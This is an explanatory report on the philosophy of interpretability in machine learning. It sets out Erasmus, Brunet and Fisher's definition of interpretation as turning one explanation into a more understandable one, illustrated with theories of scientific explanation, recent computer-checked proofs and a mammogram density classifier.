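# Interpretability as making an explanation more understandable

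## Explanation, understanding and the disputed word "interpretability"

Interpretability is a term from machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. In its loosest sense, it means how well people can understand what such a program does and why. Researchers also use the term in several stricter senses, and they disagree about how it relates to "explainability".

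In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), the philosophers Adrian Erasmus and Tyler Brunet and the cancer researcher Eyal Fisher use the philosophy of science to try to settle what the word means. They are concerned mainly with medicine, where a doctor or a patient may want to know why a program classified a mammogram as it did. They define interpretation as something that people do to explanations. Their definition relies on a distinction between explaining a thing and understanding it, which philosophers of science have argued over since the 1940s, and is meant for artificial neural networks.

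### What a neural network is, and why people call it opaque

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parts. It takes in one list of numbers and puts out another. In a program that sorts photographs of animals, the first list holds the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, and the second holds a score for each label, such as "cat" or "dog". The program gives the photograph the label with the highest score.

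Between the input and the output lie layers of simple units, or nodes. Each node takes the numbers that reach it from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Suppose a node receives the numbers 0.5 and 0.2, and has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.1. The sum is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.9. A common choice of *f* leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this node sends 0.9 to the next layer. The function *f* must be nonlinear, because any number of layers of plain weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A basic network has no steps harder than this one, but it has a great many of them, and large networks have billions of weights.

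In supervised learning, which Räz (2024) describes in general terms in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, engineers collect examples that pair an input with the right answer, such as a picture and the name of the animal in it. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap between its outputs and the right answers. The engineers keep some examples back and use them afterwards to check whether the network also does well on pictures it wasn't trained on. If it does, they have a function that fits the data and generalises. The weights are whatever numbers reduced the error, and no engineer chose any of them for a reason they could cite.

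This is why people call networks opaque, or "black boxes". Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes two kinds of opacity. In the first, the observer cannot inspect the inside of the model, for instance because a company keeps it secret. In the second, the observer can see everything but cannot make sense of it, because there is too much of it and the parts depend on one another. Publishing the weights removes only the first kind. A person who has every weight could recompute the network's output exactly by hand, given enough time. But their full account of why the network labelled a picture "cat" would be a list of multiplications and additions, with no reference to ears or fur.

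Whether such a list counts as an explanation depends on what an explanation is.

### The parts of an explanation

In a stock example that Räz uses, a window shatters because someone threw a rock at it. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, here the shattering of the window, and whatever explains it the explanans, here the statement about the rock. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) built the modern discussion around these two terms, which come from the Latin *explanare*. Erasmus and colleagues add a third part, the process of explanation, which connects the other two. In this example the connection is causal, since the rock hit the pane and broke it. A true statement with no connection to the broken glass, such as "It was a Tuesday", would not explain why the window shattered.

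An explanation consists of an explanans, an explanandum and the process that connects them. This definition does not require anyone to understand the explanation. A phenomenon is explainable if it has an explanation. Accurate information is not always an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a field guide to birds, which may describe a species accurately without explaining how it came to look or behave as it does.

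### Four accounts of scientific explanation

Philosophers have never agreed on what makes information an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues take the four theories that have drawn the most attention and argue that a network's output has an explanation under each of them.

The oldest of these accounts is Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means, roughly, "having to do with laws"). It treats an explanation as a deductive argument whose premises are general laws and statements of particular conditions, and whose conclusion describes the event. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly, then rises quickly. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and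 that glass conducts heat poorly. The tube therefore expands first, which gives the mercury more room, so its level falls. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands and its level rises.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation of this type. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws that the deduction needs. It must be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle. Finally, its statements must be true. They considered requiring only strong evidence instead of truth, but rejected this because an explanation could then be correct until new findings contradicted it, whereas people ordinarily say that such an explanation was never correct. Philosophers call the requirement of truth "factivity". It causes difficulty when people try to explain a complicated network with a simpler model that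 only resembles it.

The best-known objection to the account concerns a flagpole. From the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, one can deduce the length of the pole's shadow, and the deduction seems to explain the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, the angle of the sun and the same laws. This second deduction meets the same conditions, but hardly anyone would accept that the shadow explains the pole's height.

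Strict deduction also leaves out events that are only probable. John Jones has a streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and recovers. No law guarantees that penicillin will cure him, so his recovery does not follow from the fact that he took it. Carl Hempel's inductive-statistical account, developed in the 1960s, covers such cases. The explanans contains a statistical law (people with this infection who take penicillin very probably recover) and a fact about the individual (Jones took penicillin), which together make the explanandum likely but not certain. Hempel wanted the probability to be high. If fewer than half of such patients recovered, then on his view the penicillin would not explain Jones's recovery. Erasmus and colleagues put the requirement more loosely. In their example, a mutation in the BRCA1 gene explains a patient's breast cancer because it makes the disease more probable.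 A cause can make an outcome much more probable and still leave it improbable, so an explanation of a rare event can meet this looser requirement but fail Hempel's.

The causal-mechanical account, which the American philosopher Wesley Salmon published in 1984, bases explanation on causes rather than on laws, as Hempel had done. It starts from causal processes, which are physical processes that can carry a mark from one place to another. A scuffed baseball, for example, carries the scuff with it as it moves. An object's moving shadow is not a causal process, because a change to its outline at one spot disappears further on unless someone keeps interfering with the light. A causal interaction occurs when two causal processes meet and both remain changed afterwards. To explain the collision of two billiard balls, one traces each ball's path to the point of contact and describes how the contact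 changed both. The account also solves the flagpole problem, since the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse, so explanation runs only from pole to shadow.

The last family of views, known as new mechanist, owes most to a 2000 paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. As Erasmus and colleagues summarise it, to explain a phenomenon is to show, without gaps, how a set of entities regularly brings it about through their activities. The standard examples come from biology. An explanation of how a cell makes a protein lists the entities (ribosomes, messenger RNA, the molecules that deliver the amino acids) and the activities (the RNA binds to the ribosome and then moves through it step by step). It begins when the RNA binds and ends when the ribosome releases the finished protein. The process of explanation here is depiction, very often in a textbook-style diagram. Machamer,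 Darden and Craver also held that such descriptions "bottom out" at a level that practitioners of each science regard as unproblematic. A cell biologist, for example, can stop at molecules without going on to quarks. This leaves a choice for a neural network, which one could describe at the level of nodes and weights or of electric currents in a chip.

### Understanding, first set aside and then studied

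None of these accounts requires anyone to understand the explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim left this requirement out deliberately. They recognized that explanations often give people a feeling of understanding, but they attributed the feeling to familiarity and argued that it is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. A good explanation need not use familiar ideas, since the basic ideas of relativity theory are far stranger to most people than the phenomena they explain. Nor is familiarity enough, since some biologists had explained life by a familiar-sounding "vital force" but offered no laws for how the force behaves and no way to test for it. What is familiar also "varies from person to person and from time to time", but a scientific standard should not vary in this way. Hempel and Oppenheim did keep a second, theoretical sense of "understanding", in which to understand an event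 is to see it as a case of a general regularity. Every good explanation provides understanding in that sense, so understanding needs no separate study.

*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) traces how understanding returned to philosophical accounts of explanation. Michael Friedman proposed in the 1970s that science increases understanding when it reduces the number of separate phenomena that people have to accept as brute facts. He still meant this understanding to be objective, the same for everyone. In 1980, Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation answers a why-question, and that what counts as a relevant answer depends on what the questioner knows and wants to know.

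De Regt (2009), in *The epistemic value of understanding*, went further and argued, against Hempel, that science cannot achieve its aims without these pragmatic aspects of explanation. His central notion is intelligibility. By his later test, which Erasmus and colleagues quote, a theory is intelligible to scientists who can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of the theory "without performing exact calculations". A person who has all the weights of a neural network, by contrast, can perform the exact calculations but cannot see in advance where they lead.

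By the 2010s, understanding had its own literature, with competing theories. Michael Strevens holds that to understand a phenomenon is to grasp a correct scientific explanation of it, and describes grasping as a psychological state. Kareem Khalifa also speaks of grasping, but likens it to scientific knowledge. According to Erasmus and colleagues, these writers agree that a person who understands something must have an explanation of it and must also meet some further condition, which has to do with the person and which the explanation alone cannot meet.

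The first point, that everyone who understands a thing can explain it, implies that anyone who cannot explain a thing does not understand it. It does not imply that everyone who can explain a thing understands it. A physics student may write out a correct derivation without understanding it, which Erasmus and colleagues regard as an ordinary stage of learning. Whether the student has explained anything is open to dispute. Philosophers who follow van Fraassen will be inclined to doubt it, since on some versions of their view an explanation succeeds only when it produces understanding in its audience.

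### One word, several meanings

Machine-learning researchers adopted the terms "explanation" and "interpretability" mostly without these distinctions, and their definitions soon diverged. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who had devised a popular method for explaining single predictions, wrote that explanations must be interpretable, meaning that they must give people a "qualitative understanding" of how the inputs relate to the response. In this usage, interpretability is a property of explanations. A year later Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton applied the term to models instead, defining it as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision".

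Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a long survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, adopted Biran and Cotton's definition and equated interpretability with explainability. The survey became a standard reference. Also in 2018, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton concluded that the word "reflects several distinct concepts", in a phrase quoted by Erasmus and colleagues. For example, he distinguished transparency, which concerns the inner parts of a model, from post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what people can find out about a model's outputs after its training.

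Even "transparency" has no fixed meaning. Mittelstadt uses it for information about the people and institutions behind a system, such as who designed it, how they tested it and who is accountable for it. He puts the model's inner workings under interpretability, whereas Lipton had put them under transparency. Mittelstadt warns that the field has no broadly agreed definitions and that his own conventions may contradict other work. Räz treats everything called explainable AI as part of interpretability, and calls his working definition "admittedly vague".

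In *GFGE*, a paper that proposes a general framework for generating explanations, Zhong (2026) reviews the literature and reports that "no consensus has emerged". Some authors hold that if people can see how a model works inside, they also have an explanation of its outputs. Others hold that an explainable model is automatically interpretable, but that an interpretable one may still fail to yield a valid explanation. The rest use the two words interchangeably, as Miller does. Zhong then adds another pair of definitions. Because Zhong selected the papers for their variety and not through a systematic search, the review doesn't show how common each position is, but it is good evidence that all three are still in use.

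The distinction between having an explanation and understanding it matters to an argument that Erasmus and colleagues say was common in discussions of medical AI. Its first premise is that accurate answers to hard medical problems require complex networks. Its second is that complex networks are less explainable, and its third is that people who cannot explain a system's output cannot judge whether to trust it. It follows that the more accurate a system is, the less anyone can tell whether it deserves trust, which is strange because accuracy ought to count in a system's favour. Erasmus and colleagues locate the problem in the second premise. They think it is false if "less explainable" means that the output no longer has an explanation. If it means that people find the explanation harder to follow, the premise may well be true, but then an explanation still exists and the problem is that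 people struggle to understand it.

### The definition and its two premises

Their own proposal gives the words separate meanings. Interpretation is a process that turns one explanation into another that is more understandable to its user, and interpretability is the ability to provide such an interpretation. The user is whoever the explanation is meant for, such as an engineer, a doctor or a patient. The proposal rests on two premises.

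The first is that making an explanation more complex does not make the phenomenon any less explainable, which Erasmus and colleagues call the indefeasibility thesis. In the thermometer example, the single law about the expansion of mercury could be replaced with a dozen laws about the behaviour of atoms which together entail it. Few people would prefer the longer argument, but it is still a valid deduction from true laws, which is all the deductive-nomological account requires. Likewise, a mechanism with a thousand more parts is still a mechanism, and a longer causal history is still a causal history. The inductive-statistical account is less straightforward, because further facts can lower the probability of the outcome. Erasmus and colleagues accept that the explanation may then be less successful, but maintain that it is still the same kind of explanation. They accept more generally that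 added complexity can turn a good explanation into a bad one, and claim only that a bad explanation is still an explanation. A philosopher who builds understanding into the meaning of "explanation" will reject that claim.

The second premise is that an explanation may be too complex for a person to understand. Understanding depends in part on what the person already knows and how many steps they can keep in mind, and a long enough explanation will exceed anyone's limit. The limit also differs between people, so an explanation of a network that satisfies the engineer who built it may be of no use to the radiologist who has to act on its output.

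## The definition: from one explanation to a more understandable one

If the person who has to use an explanation of a network's output finds it too hard to understand, they need another one. Erasmus and colleagues base their definition of interpretation on this move from one explanation to another, so interpretation always starts from an explanation, never directly from a network, an image or a set of data.

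### Two explanations and a link

An explanation has three parts, so one can write it as a triple:

E = (explanans, process, explanandum)

An interpretation for a user *u* goes from this explanation to a second one:

E → E′, where E′ = (explanans′, process′, explanandum′) and *u* finds E′ more understandable than E

Erasmus and colleagues also use the letters E and E′, but they present the structure in diagrams. The triples and the letter *u* are this report's shorthand.

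They call E, the explanation that the user finds hard, the interpretandum, and E′, the more understandable one, the interpretans. The names copy "explanandum" and "explanans", and the structure is similar too. In an explanation, one thing accounts for another, as a thrown rock accounts for a broken window. In an interpretation, both things are explanations, and the arrow between them stands for the process of interpretation, which shows how one relates to the other.

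Their first example is a program that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. E is a deduction of the program's output from all of its weights, which hardly anyone could follow. An engineer might therefore keep only the information that bears on how the program classified one patient. The result is a new explanation, E′, which they describe as "presumably" less complex and "hopefully" more understandable.

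Interpreting E does not change the network or require discarding E. It adds a second explanation and a link between the two, so there is more to know than before. Erasmus and colleagues admit that adding this "simplifying complexity" is a counter-intuitive way to make things easier, but they regard it as an advantage. A hospital that asks for interpretations can keep a complex program, whereas insisting on simple explanations from the outset might limit it to simple and possibly weaker ones.

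### Process, product and ability

"Interpretation", like "translation", can mean an activity or its result. A translation can take a year in the first sense and have four hundred pages in the second. Machamer (2010), one of the philosophers behind the new mechanist view of explanation, warns that some of what people say about the act of interpreting makes no sense when said about the product. In the definition examined here, interpretation is the activity and the interpretans is its product. The activity can go well or badly, but only the product can be true or false.

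Erasmus and colleagues use the term "interpretation" loosely. They describe it as something a person does, as a relation between two explanations and, in one type of case, as "just a re-explanation". This rarely causes trouble, but one ambiguity matters. In their abstract, interpretation is something one does "with the aim of" producing a more understandable explanation, while in their conclusion it is a process that takes one explanation to another, more understandable one. Suppose an engineer replaces a list of weights with a coloured diagram, and the radiologist finds the diagram just as baffling. The engineer has still interpreted the explanation if interpretation requires only the aim, but not if it requires the result.

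Interpretability is the ability to provide an interpretation, and it requires succeeding in making an explanation more understandable. Anyone can try to do this, so if trying were enough, every explanation would be interpretable and the word would be useless.

On this definition, interpretability is an ability that people have, with whatever tools are available to them, even though engineers usually describe the network as interpretable. A network is interpretable to a radiologist if someone can turn an explanation of its output into one that the radiologist finds more understandable. A network can therefore become interpretable without any change to its weights, if someone invents a better method or the radiologist takes a course in statistics.

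### Interpreting data, and interpreting what is already clear

The definition applies only to explanations, but scientists often speak of interpreting data, and engineers of interpreting a network, neither of which is an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that these expressions sometimes just mean "explaining the data" or "explaining the network". They treat other uses as derivative, so that interpreting a network means interpreting an explanation that involves the network. An engineer who sets out to interpret a network already has some account of how it produces its outputs, even if only the list of its weights, and is trying to turn that account into a more understandable one.

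Under this definition, people interpret an explanation rather than the network itself, so that "interpreting" and "explaining" have different meanings. If people could interpret a network directly, interpreting it would be hard to distinguish from explaining it, and the two words would again be interchangeable, as they are in Miller's survey.

Zhong's definition of interpretability concerns how well an observer can make sense of something, whether an event, a model or an explanation. An analyst may therefore interpret a model's behaviour before constructing an explanation, which its recipient then interprets. This is closer to ordinary speech. A doctor who works out what the grey patches on a scan are seems to be interpreting the scan before there is any explanation to improve. Erasmus and colleagues would have to say that the doctor is either explaining the scan or working on an explanation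 the doctor already has. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call this division of the words "rather stipulative", but a stipulated meaning can still be useful if it sorts the cases well.

The other extreme is an explanation that the user already understands. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin wrote that explanations must be interpretable. Erasmus and colleagues try to accommodate this usage by arguing that an already understandable explanation is trivially interpretable, because it gives rise to an understandable explanation, namely itself (E′ = E in the notation above).

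The trivial case, where E′ is the same as E, does not strictly fit the definition, because no explanation is more understandable than itself. It makes sense only if the goal is an explanation that the user can understand, not just one that is easier than E. An easier explanation does not guarantee this, since E′ can be far easier than E and still be too hard for the user.

### Which parts of the explanation change

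Erasmus and colleagues sort interpretations by how much of the explanation changes. In a total interpretation, the explanans, process and explanandum of E′ all differ in some way from those of E.

In their example, someone receives an explanation derived from a medical network. Its explanandum is that a variable *v* is relevant to how the program classifies breast tissue, and its premises and intermediate steps are also about *v*. A reader who doesn't know what *v* stands for could check every step and still not know what the conclusion means. Then someone looks into how the engineers set up the system and finds that *v* stands for radiologically white tissue (tissue that shows up white on an X-ray). Replacing *v* with those words throughout yields a new explanation, whose explanandum is that the presence of radiologically white tissue is relevant to the classification.

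One could object that only the wording has changed, since *v* was white tissue all along. Whether the explanandum is new depends on whether an explanandum is a fact or a sentence that describes a fact, and Erasmus and colleagues allow both. If it is the fact, their example of a total interpretation isn't total. But the example still shows that interpretation can involve research into the system as well as a better choice of words, because the new explanation contains information that the old one lacked and that someone had to find.

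A user who cannot follow an explanation of a phenomenon often wants another explanation of the same phenomenon. Erasmus and colleagues call providing one a partial interpretation. In one version, the explanandum (what is explained) stays the same while the explanans (what explains it) changes, and the interpreter shows how the new explanans arises from the old.

Erasmus and colleagues give two explanations of why a steel bearing on a flat table moves when someone brings a magnet close to it. One can deduce the movement from the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that the magnet is near. One can also deduce it from detailed laws about the force that the field induces throughout the bearing, the laws of motion, the initial distance and the friction of the table. They add this detail to show that the longer version is still an explanation, but the example also illustrates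 partial interpretation. Someone who replaces the detailed laws with the simple law, which they together entail, carries out a partial interpretation. Nobody could work out from the simple law how fast the bearing will roll. In their later *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) also mention partial interpretation as a way to "simplify the explanans".

In another version of partial interpretation, only the process changes, while the explanans and the explanandum stay the same. Erasmus and colleagues are thinking of a deduction too long for anyone to hold in mind, such as one that relies on Georges Gonthier's 2005 computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. A proof alone doesn't explain an event, but it can be the process in an explanation.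 Suppose someone asks why no mapmaker has ever needed a fifth colour. The explanans consists of basic facts about regions on a flat surface, and the proof leads from them to the conclusion. Interpreting this explanation means finding a simpler or shorter proof.

Mathematicians have done so. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) traces the method back to Alfred Kempe, who published a flawed proof in 1879. Mathematicians assume that some map needs a fifth colour and take the smallest such map. They then list small patterns of regions such that every map must contain at least one of them. If they remove a pattern from the smallest map, four colours are enough for what is left. Finally, they show that every pattern on the list can be put back without using a fifth colour. The map therefore never needed a fifth colour, which contradicts the assumption.

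Kempe's list had six patterns, but his argument failed for one of them, the region with five neighbours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with a list of 1,482 patterns, which they checked by computer. A second team later proved it with only 633 patterns. *A new proof of the four-colour theorem* (1996), which announced the result, describes it as "still using a computer, but simpler than Appel and Haken's in several respects".

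Reducing the patterns from 1,482 to 633 comes about as close as possible to changing only the process. E′ is more understandable than E, but 633 patterns are still too many for a person to work through. The graph theorist Carsten Thomassen, who helped produce another computer proof in 2026, told Quanta Magazine, "What I would like is a proof without the use of a computer." In the definition's terms, the existing computer proofs are interpretanda, and Thomassen is still looking for an interpretans.

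A more extreme case is from November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right, that the code compiled and proved exactly this statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted it. None of these checks required a person to follow the argument, so people could know that the deduction was valid even though nobody had followed it.

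Others immediately began shortening it. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers found that deleting the code the final theorem did not depend on would remove only about 8 per cent, and their trimmed version never compiled. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. The new version reaches the same conclusion from the same library of established mathematics, but is far shorter.

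These examples differ in which parts of E carry over to E′:

| Interpretation | Explanans | Process | Explanandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total: "radiologically white tissue" replaces *v* | changes | changes | changes |
| Partial: one simple law replaces detailed laws about the steel bearing | changes | still a deduction, with different steps | same |
| Partial: a shorter proof replaces a longer one | same | changes | same |
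| Trivial: the user already understands E | same | same | same |

The steel bearing example shows that the boundaries between types of interpretation depend on how finely one distinguishes processes. New premises nearly always need new steps, so the process stays the same only in that it is still a deduction. But if all deductions counted as the same process, replacing a long proof with a short one would count as no change. On a strict reading, some cases are neither total nor partial interpretation. For example, an engineer who narrows an explanation to a single patient changes the explanandum and the explanans but may go on deducing in the same way. Erasmus and colleagues recommend total interpretation when partial interpretation fails, which suggests that they count any change of explanandum as total. This is the change that matters to the user, because the new explanation is no longer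 about what they asked.

### When the new explanation is about something else

Taken literally, a process that leads from one explanation to a more understandable one could end with an explanation of something unrelated. An engineer might give a radiologist an account of why mercury rises in a thermometer. That is easier to follow than a few million multiplications, but it would not help the radiologist understand the mammogram program. The link between E and E′ therefore has to rule out unrelated explanations.

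Erasmus and colleagues raise this problem themselves. If E explains *x* but the user cannot understand E, how must E be related to E′, an explanation of some other phenomenon *x*′, for understanding E′ to help the user understand *x*? The answer is easy for *v*, because *v* and radiologically white tissue are the same thing. Their harder example replaces radiological whiteness with tissue density. They allow this if there is "some justification" for it, and they hope that density will provide some understanding that whiteness does not.

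The proviso is important. Dense tissue and many tumours both look white on a mammogram. If a program responds to whiteness, an explanation in terms of density will be right for most images and wrong for some. A doctor who relies on that explanation may feel that the program makes sense and still misjudge it on the images where a mistake would be most serious.

Erasmus and colleagues propose three relations that can connect the two explanations:

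- Approximation: E′ relies on a simpler model whose outputs are close to the network's, by some chosen measure.
- Isomorphism: E′ has the same structure as E, but in a form that the user knows better.
- Restriction: E′ explains only some of the cases that E explains, such as the classification of a single image.

They claim that these relations are good places to start looking, and that if E′ approximates E, for instance, there is "some reason to think" that E′ can help with *x*. They do not claim that any of these relations guarantees understanding, which they think depends too much on the user's psychology. Their answer gives researchers a strategy, but no rule for deciding whether someone who has understood E′ has thereby understood anything about *x*.

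Approximation also raises a problem about truth. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez follows the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in arguing that a simpler stand-in never matches the original network perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. Erasmus and colleagues hold that an explanation must map accurately onto the world. So if E′ is meant to explain why the network gave its output, it rests on a false premise and fails their own standard for an explanation. They could reply that E′ truly explains what the stand-in does. But the stand-in is a different model, so they would again have to show what connects its behaviour to the network's.

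Knowing the link may itself be part of understanding, which is one reason to care about it. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* defends a "Nexus Principle", according to which a person's understanding improves in proportion to their explanatory information, including information about how different explanations of a phenomenon bear on one another. For example, oxygen is relevant to every fire but is rarely the best explanation of one, and someone who grasps this understands fires better than someone who knows only that they need oxygen. By the same reasoning, a user who knows how E′ relates to E understands more than a user who has only E′. The principle concerns correct explanations of a single phenomenon, so it supports partial interpretations more directly than total ones.

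Checking that E′ approximates E requires some understanding of E, but the user turned to E′ because E was too hard to understand. In most practical cases, an engineer will have to check the approximation, and the doctor or patient will have to trust the engineer. The definition allows this, but the user's understanding of the network can then be no better than the engineer's check.

### What makes an explanation more understandable

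The definition depends on the words "more understandable", which Erasmus and colleagues do not explain. They acknowledge that people can use the framework only after making theoretical choices about which features of explanations provide understanding, and that without these choices nobody can assess whether an interpretation has succeeded. They leave that work to others, particularly social scientists, and add only that the answer will depend partly on who the user is.

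David Watson and Luciano Floridi have proposed a formal "explanation game" that scores explanations for accuracy, simplicity and relevance, where "simplicity" means being understandable to a given person. Erasmus and colleagues count this game as a description of interpretation, but they warn against assuming that only simple models are understandable.

The recent proofs support the warning, at least if one measures simplicity by length. Jay reports that Sernau's team published two versions of the rewritten Riemann proof. They wrote the 76,000-line version purely to be short. The other version, meant to be easier for human readers to understand, is roughly four times as long, with about 300,000 lines of code, a clearer structure, extensive notes and a guide to navigating it.

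The 2026 proof of the four-colour theorem uses 8,202 patterns, more than five times as many as Appel and Haken used, and Quanta Magazine calls it more complicated in some ways than its predecessors. But it revealed unknown structure in the networks of points and lines that represent maps, and it led to a much faster method of colouring them. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) call their result a "significant generalization" of the theorem, so they have changed the conclusion as well as the proof. A graph theorist may well understand more after reading it than after reading the shorter proof, but a mapmaker probably would not.

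Theories that tie understanding to what a person can do offer a firmer test. Páez draws on the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, for whom someone who understands a thing can tell what would have happened if conditions had been different. This test and a test of familiar vocabulary can give different results. A reader who learns that *v* stands for radiologically white tissue now knows what the conclusion means, so the interpretation has succeeded in that respect. But it has achieved very little by the what-if test, because the reader still cannot tell how much less white tissue an image would need to contain before the program changed its answer.

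## A mammogram classifier explained in four ways

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston built the mammogram program that Erasmus and colleagues use as their main example, and radiologists at the hospital began using it in 2018. The program rates how dense the breast tissue is and does not look for tumours. It uses the four categories of a standard scale: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous (mostly dense) and dense. Dense tissue raises a woman's risk of breast cancer and can hide a cancer on the image. By 2022, 38 US states had laws on telling patients about breast density, although radiologists' ratings vary widely, as Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues note in *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density* (2022).

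### The classifier's record

Lehman, Yala and colleagues (2019), in *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning*, trained a network on 41,479 mammograms, each of which came with an experienced radiologist's rating. They then compared the network's ratings with those of radiologists in three settings:

| Compared with | Mammograms | Agreement, four categories | Agreement, two categories | Kappa |
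|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original radiologist's rating (test set) | 8,677 | 77% | 87% | 0.67 |
| A consensus of five radiologists | 500 | – | – | 0.78 |
| The radiologist in the clinic | 10,763 | 90% | 94% | 0.85 |

The two-category comparison groups heterogeneous with dense tissue, and fatty with scattered. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The percentages come from MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer*, which also reports that commercial programs of the time reached a kappa of about 0.6 at most.

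Erasmus and colleagues report the same percentages and give the size of the whole dataset, 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. Their count of test images, 8,977, is 300 too high, probably because of a slip.

The clinic figures look better than the test figures, but they measure something different. In the test, radiologists had rated the images years earlier, without the network. In the clinic, the radiologist saw the network's rating of each scan and accepted or rejected it. A radiologist who cannot decide between scattered and heterogeneous may well accept the network's rating. In *AI effective for assessing breast density*, Yee quotes Lehman's team describing the clinic result as the share of ratings that radiologists accepted.

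The consensus of five radiologists is a better check, because they did not see the network's ratings. The network agreed more closely with this consensus than with the single radiologists in the test. Since accuracy here means agreement with radiologists, this suggests that some of the network's measured error in the test came from the radiologists' own inconsistency.

### Eleven million weights

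Erasmus and colleagues identify the network as a ResNet-18, a standard design for recognising images that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). It has 18 layers with weights, and the first 17 are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies small grids of weights, called filters, to every part of the image. A simple three-by-three filter multiplies the nine pixel values beneath it by its nine weights, adds up the products, records the sum and moves along. Later layers do the same with the results of earlier ones. The last layer turns 512 numbers into one score for each category.

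The design also has shortcut connections. If a pair of layers receives *x* and computes *F*(*x*), the network passes on *F*(*x*) + *x*, so the two layers only have to learn what to change in *x*.

The standard version sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and has 11,689,512 weights and biases, according to the *resnet18* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library. With four categories, the last layer shrinks from 513,000 of these numbers to 2,052, which leaves 11,178,564 in total. At 500 numbers to a page, they would fill more than 22,000 pages. The calculation is even longer, because each filter works on every part of the image. Rating a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.8 billion multiplications, each with an addition. A person who did one multiplication and its addition each second, without stopping, would need 57 years to check a single rating.

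### A deduction from weights and pixels

Suppose the network has rated a certain mammogram as dense. Under the deductive-nomological account, an explanation is a valid deduction from laws and particular facts, and Erasmus and colleagues propose one along these lines:

1. For any image, the network computes four scores from the pixel values, by the following steps and with the following weights. (Here come the 11 million numbers.)
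2. The network gives an image the category with the highest score.
3. This mammogram has the following pixel values.
4. Therefore, the network rates this mammogram as dense.

Statements 1 and 2 are the laws, and statement 3 is the particular fact. Erasmus and colleagues also list the network's output among the premises, but the deduction does not need it, and a premise that contained the rating would make the argument circular.

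They call this an explanation-sketch, Hempel's term for an outline to be filled in, in this case with a full trace of the computation. The philosopher Peter Railton called the complete version of an explanation an "ideal explanatory text", and held that ordinary explanations work by conveying part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* includes the objection that a text too long to compute with and full of irrelevant detail is a strange ideal. The network's trace is short enough to compute with, since the classifier takes less than a second per image, but the irrelevant detail is a more serious problem.

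### Longer explanations and hexed salt

He and colleagues also built a network with 152 layers, which needs 11.3 billion multiplications per image. If the hospital switched to a network of that size, the deduction would be about six times as long but still a deduction. For the classifier, the indefeasibility thesis implies that making an explanation more complex does not by itself make the phenomenon less explainable.

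In the thermometer example, the argument for the thesis was that a deduction stays valid when detailed laws replace the simple law that they entail. That argument is about a longer explanation of the same event, but a rating by an 18-layer network and a rating by a 152-layer network are different events. Erasmus and colleagues move between the two cases without comment. Still, the recipe for the deduction works for a network of any size if someone has its program and weights, and this supports their conclusion about networks more directly than the general argument does.

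Erasmus and colleagues use an old example to distinguish adding complexity to an explanation from adding irrelevance. A witch touches some table salt with her wand, and the hexed salt then dissolves in water. One can deduce this from the law that all salt dissolves in water, and also mention the hex. They regard the result as a worse explanation, but still an explanation, because the deduction still works. If someone replaces the law with the claim that all and only hexed salt dissolves, the explanation fails because the new premise is false. Erasmus and colleagues attribute this failure to the change of premise, not to added complexity.

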